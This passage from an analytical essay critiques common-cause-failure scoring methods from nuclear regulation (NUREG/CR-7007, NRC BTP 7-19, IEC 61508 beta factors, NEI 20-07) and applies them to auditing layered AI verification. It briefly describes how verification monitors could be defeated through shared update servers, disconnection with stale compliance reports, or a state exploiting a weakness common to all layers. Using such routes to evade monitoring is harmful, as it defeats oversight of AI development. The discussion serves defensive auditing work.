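| Logic, 0.733 | 0.400 → 0.293 | 1.000 → 0.733 |
| Sum | 1.515 | 3.463 |
| Raw score | 152 | 346 |
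| Normalized score | 0.56 | 1.28 |

The arithmetic is correct, and the operator concludes that the backup can respond to the failures found in the analysis. But most of the improvement comes from inherent credit. The operator's own marks for technology, function and signal total 153 points, or 0.57, almost the same as the existing system's score. The worksheet added the other 193 points automatically. Some of them reflect the operator's decision to choose another manufacturer, but the worksheet would have added them anyway.

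The operator marked the backup as having a different response time, which is worth 10 points, but no such difference appears in the description of the design. The backup would have passed easily without those points, but a design close to the threshold might not. A reviewer would need to ask for the reason behind each mark as well as check the sum.

### Passing with two marks

The following tests measure how much a designer has to choose deliberately to pass. They are not part of NUREG/CR-7007, but anyone can repeat them with its weights and its rules for inherent credit.

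Suppose the user enters a single X, for different technologies. The worksheet gives inherent credit for 12 more criteria, so that one decision earns points for 13 of the 25:

- Design: 0.667 × 1.000 = 0.667
- Equipment manufacturer: 0.400 × 0.250 = 0.100
- Logic processing equipment: 0.700 × 0.644 = 0.451
- Life-cycle: 0.700 × 0.683 = 0.478
- Logic: 1.000 × 0.733 = 0.733

The total is 2.429, which gives a raw score of about 243 and a normalized score of 0.90. The designer's one choice has therefore earned 90% of the score needed to pass.

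A second X, for signals sensed through different physical effects, adds 43 points. This raises the score to about 286, or 1.06, so the design passes.

If the second X is instead for a different underlying mechanism, the score is about 273, or 1.01. This design also passes, although it gets no points for signal diversity. Both of its systems could be reading the same water-level sensor, which is how Preckshot's type 1 failures happen. An analyst using the original method would have found that sensor on the block diagram. Under the scoring method, a shared sensor doesn't automatically fail a design, because points from one attribute can make up for a zero in another.

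The three strategies are stricter about this because each requires signal diversity. But the team's overview of strategies A and B lists a different underlying mechanism as inherent, while the worksheet gives credit for it only if the user enters an X. If the worksheet followed the overview, a single X for different technologies would score 273 and pass.

NUREG/CR-7007 tells users to check inherent credit. For example, if the same company makes both systems, the designer should not take the automatic points for different manufacturers. Typing any other character in the box for intentional credit cancels them. The default still favours the applicant, because the points stay unless somebody notices that they are wrong. In AI verification, one company might well supply both a chip feature and an attached monitor, so an auditor would do better to start with the inherent credit switched off.

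### Does common use show that something works?

The attribute weights are based on the assumption that engineers most often use what works best. NUREG/CR-7007 argues that the surveyed strategies reflect past failures and engineering judgement, and that practices survive in later designs because they were effective. This is plausible for an industry with many failures to learn from, but common-cause failures of whole protection systems are so rare that a useless kind of diversity could stay popular for decades without anyone noticing.

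A practice might be common for reasons other than its effectiveness. A plant can use different signals only if it can measure different quantities, so signal diversity partly reflects which sensors are available. Rules and custom also affect how common a practice is, and a count of designs cannot separate any of these factors from effectiveness.

The 15 cases are also weaker evidence than 15 operating systems would be. Four are only recommendations, and two of those are versions of the same European position, one with different technologies and one without. Two of the nuclear plants, Lungmen in Taiwan and Olkiluoto 3, did not yet have their systems fully in place. That leaves nine cases with any operating history, and the weights are not based on their failure records.

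### Are the attributes chosen independently?

NUREG/CR-7007 assumes that the decision to use one attribute is "sufficiently independent" of the decision to use the others. On this view, each attribute addresses types of failure that the others handle less well, so it makes sense to add their points.

This is hard to reconcile with the rest of NUREG/CR-7007. Inherent credit exists only because the choices are connected, and the report bases its three strategies on technology because technology strongly affects most of the other attributes. It also observes that choosing a different manufacturer is generally equivalent to choosing a different design organisation, yet the worksheet awards points for both.

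Preckshot left open how often to count a choice that affects several attributes, and the worksheet counts it under each one. This is defensible, because a change from digital to analogue does alter the circuits, the tools and the skills of the people involved. But all of those points depend on the backup being analogue. If it turned out to contain a small digital controller, most of the 243 points would be in doubt.

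### An average as a pass mark

Because the pass mark is the sample's average, a good part of the sample would normally fall below it. Appendix A shows the individual scores only as bars on a chart, but the survey tables and the published weights are enough to recalculate them. Seven of the 15 cases score below 271, including three nuclear plants: Chooz B in France at about 231 (0.85), Ulchin in South Korea at 235 (0.87) and Temelín in the Czech Republic at 249 (0.92).

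The same calculation gives about 380 for strategy A (1.40), 356 for strategy B (1.31) and 266 for strategy C (0.98). Strategy C narrowly misses the threshold in the appendix even though the main text presents it as acceptable, so the same design could satisfy one part of the NRC report and fall short of the other.

NUREG/CR-7007 justifies the average as a reasonable middle between strategies that used a lot of diversity and strategies that did not. It also argues that a design scoring above 1.0 would be acceptable to the engineers whose work makes up the sample, but this is hard to accept because nearly half of those engineers' own designs score below 1.0.

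The average also depends on which cases the team left out. With the published weights, the six aircraft and spacecraft score between about 49 and 166. The Boeing 777 gets about 52, or 0.19, but this does not measure how safe its flight controls are. If those six had counted towards the average, the pass mark would have been about 235 instead of 271, and the design with only one mark would have passed. The team had sensible reasons for excluding them, since an aircraft in flight cannot shut down and wait, as a reactor can. But the resulting pass mark compares a design only with others whose designers chose diversity, so it cannot show whether diversity was a better use of resources than the careful development that the aerospace designers preferred.

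### Numbers that disagree

Appendix A contains several inconsistencies, some of which affect the result. The most visible is in the number used to convert raw scores into normalized ones, which is 271 in the formula and the worked example, 259 in the sentence that introduces the formula, and 286 in the instructions for building the worksheet. Strategy C passes with 259 but fails with 271. The design with different technologies and a different mechanism passes with 271 but fails with 286.

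The reported sample size varies too. It is 15 in most of the appendix, but one paragraph bases the average on 16 strategies and the next on 15. The table of weights counts three criteria 16 times each, which is impossible in a sample of 15.

A recount of the survey tables points to a likely explanation. Six criteria appear once too often in the table of weights, and they are exactly the six that the Austrian railway used. The text lists that railway among the excluded cases, but it seems to have stayed in the calculation. With the railway included, the average and spread come out at about 271 and 64, as published. Without it, the 15 named cases average about 282 with the published weights, or about 275 if the weights are also corrected. (One further criterion, a different data bus, appears to have been counted once too few.)

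The effect on most designs is small, a few hundredths of a point on the normalized scale. It matters mainly for designs near the threshold, and the survey includes several. Lungmen scores about 273, so it passes with the published average but fails with the recalculated one.

The formulas that users can copy into a spreadsheet also contain misprints. One gives "different designers, engineers or programmers" the weight meant for "different design companies", which doubles the points for that criterion. Another adds up the life-cycle boxes instead of the logic boxes. A user who copied both would score the existing system in the reactor example at about 122 instead of 152, and the backup at about 353 instead of 346. The NRC also released a finished spreadsheet, so the misprints mostly affect people who rebuild the tool from the printed pages. Anyone adapting the tool for AI verification would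 be rebuilding it this way, and should first check that their version reproduces 152 and 346.

### The team's defence

The main text of NUREG/CR-7007 concedes that the effect of diversity "cannot be quantitatively determined at present", so the Oak Ridge team did not present the score as a measurement. The score is meant to make reviews more consistent. Before the worksheet, two reviewers could disagree about the same pair of systems without being able to say exactly where they differed. With it, they fill in the same 25 lines, and any disagreement shows up on a particular line. This is useful even if the weights are wrong. The team expects the weights to change as more information becomes available, and notes that the structure would still work with different ones.

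NUREG/CR-7007 also tested the score on two real types of backup. A generic Westinghouse system, which acts if the reactor fails to trip when it should, scored 291, or 1.07. A backup proposed for a digital protection system at an American reactor scored 336, or 1.24. The team took both results as support for the threshold, because the NRC had approved systems like the first and had judged the second sufficiently diverse.

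The two passes are weak support because both systems would also have passed a much lower threshold. A harder test would have checked whether designs that reviewers had rejected, or systems that had failed together, scored below 1.0. The Westinghouse result also shows how much the total depends on function. That system uses the same manufacturer and processor architecture, but it outscores strategy C, which requires both to differ, mainly because it gets credit for all three functional criteria, worth 60 points, while strategy C gets credit for only one, worth 20.

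The most important safeguard in NUREG/CR-7007 is its instruction that users should justify every difference they claim, and that the differences should address the failure found in the earlier analysis. If the analysis found a software failure, the design needs credit under the logic attribute, however many points it has elsewhere. The worksheet does not enforce this, so a reviewer has to compare the marks with the original list of vulnerabilities before looking at the total.

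## How regulators and engineers have used the score

NUREG/CR-7007 proposed a normalized score of 1.0 as the acceptance threshold, but the NRC's reviewers do not treat that score as a threshold. In Revision 9 of its review guidance, Branch Technical Position 7-19 (May 2024), the NRC lists NUREG/CR-7007 as a useful reference but warns that the scoring method "has not been benchmarked and should not be used as the sole basis" for showing that a design is diverse enough.

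The entry does not define "benchmarked". Engineers usually use the word to mean comparing a method's results with cases whose answers they already know. The Oak Ridge team's trial on two favoured backups did not make that comparison for failures.

The words "sole basis" allow an applicant to submit a score alongside other evidence. The guidance is also not binding. An applicant may depart from it, but has to identify the differences and explain how the alternative complies with the regulations. An applicant who submitted only a score would have to give that explanation despite the guidance's explicit warning against relying on a score alone.

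### How the warning entered the guidance

The NRC published NUREG/CR-7007 in February 2010 and proposed Revision 6 of the guidance a month later. The NRC's marked-up draft of that revision lists NUREG/CR-6303, Preckshot's method, among the relevant documents, but not NUREG/CR-7007. According to the NRC's 2012 notice of the final version, the staff took account of public comments and recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards.

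The NRC's August 2015 draft of Revision 7 also omits NUREG/CR-7007, but the staff were still working on how to judge "sufficient diversity". They wrote that reviewers should decide this case by case, and suggested that a set of attributes, criteria and an evaluation process might make the answer more objective. Their suggestion is close to the NUREG/CR-7007 worksheet, but without the numerical scores.

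In the draft, the staff called functional and signal diversity particularly effective, whereas the worksheet ranks function sixth of its seven attributes by weight. The staff also rejected any claim of diversity based only on different manufacturers' names.

By January 2021, when the NRC issued Revision 8, the staff had added NUREG/CR-7007 to the list, with the same warning, word for word, as in 2024. The NRC's *Analysis of Public Comments on Branch Technical Position 7-19* covers eight letters that five commenters sent about the draft of that revision. The letters discussed accident criteria, terminology and the scope of the guidance, but none mentioned the score. If applicants had been relying on scores to win approval, someone would probably have asked how reviewers would treat a score.

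The staff cited NUREG/CR-7007 twice in their replies. When Thomas Gurdziel, a member of the public, asked why all the references were American, the staff pointed to NUREG/CR-7007, which draws on several international standards. In that reply they used it as a survey of practice, not as a scoring tool.

The other reply went to Ken Scarola of Nuclear Automation Engineering, who wanted the guidance to define "adequate diversity". He proposed that it mean enough diversity to prevent a design defect from being triggered in both parts of a system at once, even if both contain it. The staff refused because they wanted to leave room for differences between systems. They said reviewers would check whether an application contained an analysis comparable to NUREG/CR-6303 and NUREG/CR-7007. In Revision 9, the acceptance criteria for diversity within a system mention neither report.

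NRC staff and the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, also briefed a subcommittee of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards on the August 2020 draft of Revision 8. According to the NRC's transcript, the chairman said at the meeting that the committee speaks only through its published letters. Remarks by individual members are therefore not a committee position on the score.

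### Conditions instead of points

The 2015 draft shows how diversity inside a single system can be enough, using the example of a protection system with two channels on one type of digital equipment and two on another. If a NUREG/CR-6303 analysis finds that one cause could not disable both types, the plant needs no further backup against that failure.

In Revision 9, the NRC sets five conditions for accepting such a claim:

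- Each diverse part can perform every safety function by itself.
- The parts are diverse enough to work without relying on common components, and are not vulnerable to the same common-cause failure.
- They share no power supply, memory, data bus or communications module whose failure could stop the safety function. They also share no engineering or maintenance tool whose failure could affect all of them.
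- Each part is reliable and available in the conditions in which the plant would need it.
- Periodic checks confirm that each part still works.

A design has to meet all five conditions, so a high total score can't make up for failing one. The design that scored 1.01 might still have a shared sensor, which would violate the second condition if an applicant claimed diversity within one protection system.

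The worksheet also has no line for a shared power supply or maintenance tool. Two AI monitors from different companies could score high and still receive their software updates through the same server. Under the NRC's third condition, a reviewer would have to ask what happens if that server is compromised.

Revision 9 also makes shared software easier to find. Preckshot's blocks could consist of hardware alone but not software alone. Scarola pointed out that a defect in a reusable piece of software would affect every safety function that uses it, possibly on several processors. The staff agreed, so a block can now be a subroutine, such as one that counts the channels' votes, and a reviewer can trace it across computers that otherwise look different.

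Reviewers must consider systems that act wrongly as well as systems that fail to act. The NRC gives the example of an emergency cooling system that starts only partly while the display shows a successful start. Operators may take longer to correct this than a complete failure, because they see no sign of a problem. A diversity score does not distinguish between these two kinds of failure. The distinction also matters for AI monitors, since one that wrongly reports compliance could do more harm than one that is visibly broken.

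### Testing and other ways to rule out a failure

Besides using diversity, an applicant can remove a common-cause failure from consideration by testing a system so completely that no hidden design defect could remain. The tests must cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs, every path through the logic and every change between operating modes. The tested system must accurately represent the one that the plant will install.

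Only very simple equipment can meet this standard. For example, a device with 20 on/off inputs has 2²⁰ (about a million) input combinations. If its response also depends on the previous combination, there are 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) pairs to test, which would take about 35 years at a thousand tests a second. A small device that only compares two readings might qualify, but the software in a network monitor would not.

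The guidance also accepts other measures if the applicant can justify them. One example is a watchdog timer that is independent of the digital system's software and moves the equipment to a safe state when the software stops responding. Preckshot's method gave ordinary watchdogs little credit. An independent timer could handle a program that stops, but not one that keeps running normally and gives the wrong answer.

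Scarola said he knew of no measure except diversity and testability that could eliminate a design defect from consideration. The staff agreed that these were the only two they had approved "at this time", but they allowed for new techniques. An applicant proposing one has to identify the vulnerabilities it addresses, explain how it works and say how its effectiveness will be demonstrated.

The trade association later objected to the draft of Revision 9, which called for independent confirmation that any hazard analysis behind such a measure was "correct and complete". It argued that this went beyond reasonable assurance. In the NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan*, the staff replied that plants need diversity because nobody can ensure that a design is completely free of common-cause failures, so an applicant who wants to provide less diversity should justify its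 confidence in the design. The final text calls for an analysis that is "sufficiently correct and complete" and no longer requires independent confirmation.

For less important equipment, an applicant can make a qualitative case based on the design's features, the quality of its development and its operating history. The NRC does not accept one for the most important systems, such as those that shut down the reactor.

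### The 2023 decision on risk

In August 2022 the staff asked the Commission to relax the 1993 policy's requirement for a diverse means and to allow risk-based arguments as well, which could justify leaving out a diverse automatic backup. The Commission approved the proposal with edits on 25 May 2023, in SRM-SECY-22-0076.

The new policy keeps the four-point structure of 1993 but makes each point more flexible. The depth of the assessment now depends on how much the digital system matters to the plant's overall risk. The applicant can use realistic accident calculations, a risk-informed approach or both. An applicant can also show that measures other than diversity reasonably prevent or mitigate a failure, or that the failure is not significant to risk. If a failure is significant and the other measures are inadequate, the applicant must still provide a diverse means. The control room still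 needs diverse displays and manual controls, unless the applicant proposes an equally safe alternative.

The risk calculation estimates how much a common-cause failure adds to the yearly frequency of damage to the reactor core. For a single type of accident, a simplified version is:

added core damage frequency = frequency of the accident × probability of the common-cause failure × probability that the remaining defences fail

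In the strictest version, the applicant assumes that the common-cause failure happens, setting its probability to 1. The failure counts as insignificant if it raises the frequency of core damage by less than one in a million per year and the frequency of a large early release of radioactivity by less than one in ten million per year. The applicant must also satisfy the NRC's broader rules for risk-informed decisions, which include keeping adequate safety margins.

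Suppose an accident happens once in 100 years, and the remaining defences would fail once in 1,000 attempts. These figures are invented for illustration. With the common-cause failure assumed, the added frequency is

0.01 × 1 × 0.001 = 0.00001 per year

That is ten times the limit for core damage. If the applicant could instead justify a 1% probability for the common-cause failure, the result would fall to 0.0000001 per year, a tenth of the limit. Only the assumed probability differs between the two calculations.

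The NRC allows applicants to assume a conservative failure probability below 1. They must give a technical basis showing that enough defence in depth remains, and examine how the assumption affects the uncertainty of the result. The trade association complained that the guidance pushed applicants towards a probability of 1 or another high value. The staff disagreed and said there was too little experience with digital systems to quantify the probability of such failures with confidence.

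If a failure is insignificant, the NRC considers ordinary design and verification processes enough to address it. The decision then doesn't depend on the amount of diversity, so a system that scored zero could pass. This approach relies on detailed models of how reactor accidents develop, and AI verification has no comparable models. An auditor could still borrow the starting assumption of the strictest version of this approach, that the shared failure has already happened, and ask which layers would catch a violation.

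### Licensing arguments that earn no points

In the worksheet's example, the operator added an analogue backup in case a common-cause failure coincided with a large pipe break. The licensing record includes a cheaper solution to the same problem.

In its comments on Revision 8, the trade association noted that an earlier version of the guidance had accepted some plants' vulnerability to this combination of events, on the grounds that a large pipe normally leaks before it breaks. If the plant can detect a small leak and its operators have procedures for responding, they can act before the break. The association said that earlier licensing actions had relied on this reasoning, and asked the NRC to accept it generally, without a more detailed study of the operators' actions or an extra automatic backup.

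The staff declined to approve the argument for every plant, saying that it depends on the characteristics of each site and that applicants should evaluate whether operators can do what the procedure requires. But they added it to the guidance as a possible justification for leaving a vulnerability uncorrected. Revision 9 requires applicants who use the argument to analyze factors such as pipe layout, how the pipes crack, and what the leak detectors can sense.

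A plant that made this case successfully could keep the example's original protection system, which scored only 0.56. The leak detectors would add no points to the score because they do not perform the protection system's function. They prevent the accident from reaching the point where the plant would need it.

Another argument relies on limiting how far a fault can spread. Mark Burzynski of the firm SunPort proposed dividing a plant's ordinary control systems into segments, so that a fault in one could not cause unwanted actions everywhere. He cited Watts Bar Unit 2, a reactor in Tennessee, as a precedent. The staff agreed that segmentation was a potential solution under the guidance. It is closer to separation than to diversity, and the worksheet has no line for it either. (Scarola, who replied to several of Burzynski's comments, warned that segments sharing a network or a display could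 still fail together.)

A high score can also mislead because it does not depend on which accidents the backup must handle. NUREG/CR-7007 gave 1.07 to a generic Westinghouse backup that acts when a reactor fails to trip. In Revision 9, the NRC allows applicants to rely on a backup of this kind only if it can respond to the same accidents as the digital system it backs up, is of sufficient quality, and is not vulnerable to the same failure. A backup designed for one group of accidents may be no use in another, however different its circuits are.

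### A screening aid or a pass mark

These cases show why the score would make a poor pass mark for a reviewer following the NRC's guidance. Designs with a shared critical component can pass, while plants that control the danger in some other way can fail.

The same errors matter less when the worksheet is only a screening aid. A reviewer can use the 25 criteria to see where two systems have no claimed differences, and then examine those areas in detail. These later checks may catch an exaggerated claim in the worksheet. If the total is low, the reviewer would ask about leak detection, segmentation or operator action instead of ending the review.

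The drawback of having no pass mark is that reviewers' decisions are harder to predict, and Scarola's request for a definition suggests that this was still a problem a decade after NUREG/CR-7007. The five conditions in Revision 9 help, but one still requires the parts of a system to be "sufficiently diverse", which two reviewers could interpret differently.

The guidance sets firm numerical limits on radiation doses and on the frequency of core damage and large releases, but it does not set a minimum amount of diversity. An AI auditor who followed this example would use the worksheet to decide which shared weaknesses to investigate, and would base the verdict on whether a violation could go undetected if one of those weaknesses defeated several layers at once.

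## Two other scoring methods: the beta-factor checklist and hazard analysis

A normalized score from NUREG/CR-7007 is not a probability, so a risk analyst cannot use it in the core damage calculation that the NRC now accepts. Engineers in other industries have a beta-factor checklist that produces a number for such calculations. The US nuclear industry has proposed a hazard analysis method, which starts from the ways a system could cause harm and scores the measures taken against each one.

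### The beta factor

The beta factor is the share of a channel's failures that also disable all the other channels. In a two-channel system, if 5 of every 100 failures in one channel also disable the other, beta is 5%.

Suppose each of two channels fails with probability p. Beta splits that probability into a shared part, βp, and a separate part, (1 − β)p. Both channels fail if the shared cause occurs or if two separate failures happen to coincide:

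P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.01 and a beta of 5%, this gives

0.0005 + 0.00009 = 0.00059

or about 0.0006. If the channels were statistically independent, the answer would be 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so a fairly small beta has made a joint failure almost six times as likely.

The shared part exceeds the independent part once beta is larger than p. In this example, a beta of only 1% doubles the chance of losing both channels. With more reliable channels, the shared part makes up a larger share of the total risk, because halving p cuts the independent part to a quarter but the shared part only to a half.

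The 5% shared cause in the six-layer example at the start corresponds to a beta of about 15%, not 5%. Each layer there missed 33.5% of violations in total, so the shared event accounted for 0.05 ÷ 0.335, or about 15%, of its misses.

### How the checklist turns points into beta

IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general safety standard for electronic control systems, includes a method for estimating beta in Annex D of Part 6. The annex is "informative", so a company can comply with the standard without using it, and the method covers only hardware-related common-cause failures.

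The user works through groups of questions about the channels:

| Group | Typical subjects |
|---|---|
| Separation | Separate circuit boards, cabinets and cable routes |
| Diversity | Different technologies or sensing principles; designers who did not communicate |
| Complexity | Few inputs and outputs; years of successful use in the field |
| Analysis | A search for shared causes during design; study of failures in service |
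| Procedures | Maintenance of different channels at different times; investigation of root causes |
| Competence | Training of designers and maintainers in common-cause failure |
| Environment | Restricted access; tests for heat, humidity, vibration and interference |

Only the diversity group in the beta-factor checklist overlaps much with NUREG/CR-7007. For example, two AI monitors in the same rack, serviced by the same technician on the same afternoon, would lose points on the checklist but not on the NUREG/CR-7007 worksheet.

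O'Reilly's *Appendix 10. Scoring Criteria for BETAPLUS Common Cause Model* describes BETAPLUS, a related checklist in which each question has two maximum scores and the user can award anything from zero to the full amount. Putting the channels on separate circuit boards earns up to 85 and 55 points. Putting them in separate rooms or buildings earns up to 95 and 65, so separate boards alone can earn most of the credit for physical separation. Pairing a computer with relays earns up to 90 and 25 points, while pairing it with hard-wired electronics earns up to 70 and 25.

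BETAPLUS also includes a question that NUREG/CR-7007 lacks. O'Reilly's *BETAPLUS CCF Model, Scoring Criteria* requires the user to say whether separate people, with no communication between them, developed the diverse channels from separate requirements. Two teams working from the same faulty specification would fail that test, even if they belonged to different companies and used different tools.

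Annex D also gives each measure two values, X and Y. For failures that the equipment's self-tests don't detect, the total score is the sum of all the X and Y values. For failures that they do detect, the formula is

score = X × (Z + 1) + Y

where Z runs from 0 to 2 and rises with the coverage and frequency of the tests. The extra credit reflects the scatter that Wyman and Johnson described in hardware failures. If heat damages one channel on Monday and the other on Thursday, a test on Tuesday can save the second. Suppose a pair of controllers has X values totalling 40 and Y values totalling 35 (invented figures). The score is 75 for undetected failures. With the best possible self-tests, it is 40 × 3 + 35 = 155 for detected ones.

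The user then looks up beta in a table. The "both fail" columns show the result of the formula above for a pair of channels that each fail with probability 0.01, and are not part of the standard.

| Score | Beta, logic equipment | Both fail | Beta, sensors and actuators | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 or more | 0.5% | 0.00015 | 1% | 0.00020 |
| 70 to 120 | 1% | 0.00020 | 2% | 0.00030 |
| 45 to 70 | 2% | 0.00030 | 5% | 0.00059 |
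| Below 45 | 5% | 0.00059 | 10% | 0.00108 |

The controllers in the example get a beta of 1% for undetected failures and 0.5% for detected ones. The score bands are wide, so scores of 71 and 119 give the same beta, but a drop from 71 to 69 at least doubles it.

The method's main limit for an auditor of AI verification is that Annex D leaves software out. In the bottom row, two identical computers with no defences get a beta of 5%. But if both run the faulty program from the four-channel example, the error disables both every time, so the beta for that error is close to 100%. IEC 61508 deals with software errors in another part, by specifying how developers should work. A beta from Annex D could therefore describe how likely two network monitors are to overheat together, but not how likely they are to fail together because of a bug in shared firmware.

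### Starting from the harm

The industry's proposal is the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Guidance for Addressing Common Cause Failure* (2021), usually called NEI 20-07. It relies on two procedures from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the power companies' research organisation. Engineers use HAZCADS to identify hazards and set a target for reducing risk, then use DRAM to choose and score the measures that meet it.

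As in the strictest version of the NRC's risk calculation, the analyst first assumes that the whole digital system fails and calculates how much this adds to the yearly frequency of core damage. If the increase is no more than one in a million, the system is at level D, the least demanding. The limit rises tenfold with each level, up to one in a thousand for level A. Above that, the operator has to change the design. A second scale, for large early releases of radioactivity, has limits ten times lower, and the stricter of the two results applies.

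The next step is a hazard analysis using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a technique from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The analyst lists the losses to avoid, such as deaths or contamination, and the plant states that could lead to them. A diagram then shows who or what controls each process and what feedback each controller receives. The analyst uses the diagram to identify unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular situation.

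A command can be unsafe in four ways. For a reactor trip, the protection system might:

- fail to trip the reactor when the core produces more heat than the coolant can remove;
- trip the reactor when there is no need;
- trip it too late;
- withdraw the trip signal before the circuit breakers have responded.

The analyst turns each of these into a design requirement, then works out how it could happen. The institute's examples include a failed fan that overheats the equipment, a controller scan time that somebody sets too long, and a program that keeps using the last good reading after an operator bypasses a sensor signal. No component has to break in the bypass example, and a list of differences between two systems would be unlikely to reveal the problem.

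For the bypass, the suggested measures include a rule that operators bypass only one channel at a time and logic that removes the bypassed channel from the vote. The analysis would transfer well to AI verification. An unsafe action might be "the monitor reports compliance while the cluster is training an undeclared model", which could happen if the monitor keeps reporting the last valid reading after someone disconnects it.

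### Scoring each measure

The team then scores every measure by its attributes. The draft suggests two, the type of measure (from ad hoc action to a technical feature) and its strength:

effectiveness = log₂(attribute 1 × attribute 2 × … × constant)

The constant keeps the lowest possible score at 0.1. The values in the following example are invented, because the institute leaves the real points and thresholds to EPRI's procedures. Suppose a technical feature and high strength are each worth 4. A high-strength technical feature then scores 2 + 2 + 0.1 = 4.1. If a plant procedure is worth 3 and medium strength is worth 2, a medium-strength procedure scores about 2.7.

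The institute describes this as an information entropy calculation and argues that a scientific scoring process reduces human bias. The argument is weak because entropy in information theory is calculated from probabilities, and this formula contains none. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the team is adding points on a rescaled list. The institute calls the starting values "arbitrary" and says the result is "not probabilistic".

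If one measure falls short of the benchmark, the team can combine several. The best counts in full, the next at two-thirds of its score, the one after that at four-ninths, and so on. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute, this prevents engineers from "stacking" weak measures to reach a high target. In fact it only limits the practice. The weights add up to 3 at most, so no number of measures scoring 1.1 could match the strong technical feature. But two procedures scoring 2.7 each would reach

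2.7 + (2/3 × 2.7) = 4.5

and beat it.

The discount is always the same, which is a more serious problem for an auditor of independence. Two procedures that depend on the same tired supervisor combine in the same way as two that have nothing in common. An analyst may well find the supervisor during the hazard analysis, but would have to add a separate scenario for the shared dependence because the combined score would not reflect it.

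### The NRC's response

NEI 20-07 makes diversity optional, a clear departure from the 1993 policy. Before the institute completed the 2021 draft, NRC staff asked how applicants would show that their risk models were good enough, what would happen if a model omitted some of the system's functions, and whether the agency would have to endorse STPA itself.

The institute could cite a precedent for STPA. NuScale, a reactor developer, had used it to analyse four safety systems, and the NRC staff accepted that the analysis identified the hazards of concern. The draft also lists dozens of organisations that say they use STPA, including Boeing, Toyota and the US Air Force. This is fair evidence that the hazard analysis is useful, but it doesn't support the scores, which are an addition to STPA. NRC researchers have also studied STPA as a way to find complex shared causes, partly to identify improvements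 that would let people learn the method and use it consistently.

The Nuclear Energy Institute rewrote the proposal after the Commission relaxed its policy in 2023. The new version, *Guidance for Addressing Common Cause Failure* (2023), is a safety case, which is a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence. In its upper tiers, the institute argues that EPRI's procedures find and control common-cause failures, and each applicant supplies the evidence for its own plant. The institute also argues that separate, diverse systems address only some causes of failure and add complexity and cost.

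Outsiders have had trouble checking that argument. The institute asked the NRC to keep the draft confidential. The agency refused, explaining in *Request for Withholding Information from Public Disclosure* (2024) that much of the material was already public. Even so, a public copy has its main sections blanked out. An auditor asked to accept an AI developer's score on these terms would have to take the points on trust.

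The NRC arranged a meeting in March 2024 to discuss its staff's questions and feedback. The NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2024) then lists a "presubmittal" meeting on 24 October, at which the institute planned to describe further changes. More than three years after the 2021 draft, the NRC still had not endorsed NEI 20-07, so an auditor who borrows from it should describe it as an industry draft.

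The agency has proposed an easier route for some digital upgrades. In November 2026 it published draft guidance intended to remove the impression that operators always need prior approval to replace a reactor protection system, according to Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026). The draft also clarifies that an existing qualitative assessment method is meant for software common-cause failure. The public can comment until 20 December.

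### Three kinds of score

| | NUREG/CR-7007 | IEC 61508-6, Annex D | NEI 20-07 (2021 draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user scores | Differences between two systems | Defences against shared hardware failures | Measures against a particular way of causing harm |
| What the result means | How the design compares with the average surveyed strategy | The estimated share of a channel's failures that strike all channels | Whether the measures reach a benchmark set by the plant's risk |
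| Basis for the points | Expert ranking and frequency of use | Engineering judgement | Values chosen to separate strong measures from weak ones |

None of the three methods bases its points on a count of systems that failed together. They differ more in what happens if the points are wrong. An inflated NUREG/CR-7007 score makes a design look more typical of good practice than it is. An inflated NEI 20-07 score leaves one scenario under-protected, but a reviewer can at least see which one. Multiplying by a beta that is too low gives a probability of disaster that is also too low, and the result doesn't show the judgement behind the beta.

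### Should a checklist produce a probability?

The best reason to want a probability is that analysts already use one, whether or not they write it down. Multiplying two failure probabilities sets beta to zero, while assuming that every copy of a program fails at once sets it to 100%. EPRI's *Guideline for Performing Defense-in-Depth and Diversity Assessments for Digital Upgrades* (2004) criticised the second assumption as too restrictive. It acknowledged that there were no agreed methods for precisely estimating how often software-based equipment fails, but argued that rough estimates were good enough to show where a plant's risk lay.

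Another advantage of a beta estimate is that failure records can show it to be wrong. Suppose a checklist gives a beta of 1%, and 3 of a device's next 40 failures also disable its partner. If the estimate were right, the chance of three or more shared failures would be less than 1%. No comparable record could refute a normalized score of 1.06. Confirming a low beta takes much longer, because an operator would need about 300 failures, none of them shared, to be 95% confident that beta is below 1%.

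Liu and Ma (2026), in *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*, still describe common-cause failures and robust reliability estimates as challenges for digital systems in reactors, more than twenty years after EPRI's guideline. AI verification has no operating record from which to make such estimates.

The model also fits similar channels better than the mixed layers in AI proposals. If a chip feature misses 2% of violations and a whistleblower programme misses 30%, a beta of 5% gives a shared failure probability of 0.1% or 1.5%, depending on which layer the auditor starts from. A single beta also cannot represent a cause that defeats only some of the layers, such as the tight, loyal team in the six-layer example. Engineers have developed models with more parameters, such as the multiple beta-factor model in Rausand and Lundteigen's lecture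 slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, but an AI auditor would have to guess each added parameter.

Deliberate evasion is even harder to fit into the beta-factor model. Heat and vibration cause shared failures by chance, but a state that wants to train a forbidden AI model has every reason to look for a weakness that both channels share. Once it finds one, it can exploit it every time. A beta of 5% estimated from accidents could then jump to 100% without any change to the equipment.

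An auditor who needs a number would do better to calculate the result for several values of beta than to rely on a checklist for a single value. For six layers that each miss 30% of violations, the chance that all six miss is 0.07% if beta is zero, about 0.4% if beta is 1%, 1.6% if it is 5% and 6% if it is 20%. If the agreement would be acceptable at 0.4% but not at 6%, the decision depends on beta, which nobody has measured.

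## The Knight and Leveson experiment and the mathematics of coincident failure

Researchers have measured how often separately written programs fail together. The best-known measurement is Knight and Leveson's experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), which Preckshot cited when discussing software diversity. The experiment tested N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of the same program, all the versions run on the same inputs, and the system uses the majority answer.

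If three versions fail independently, each on one input in a thousand, a majority of them will fail on about three inputs in a million. This estimate depends on statistical independence, which earlier researchers had either assumed or studied in experiments that were not designed to test it.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

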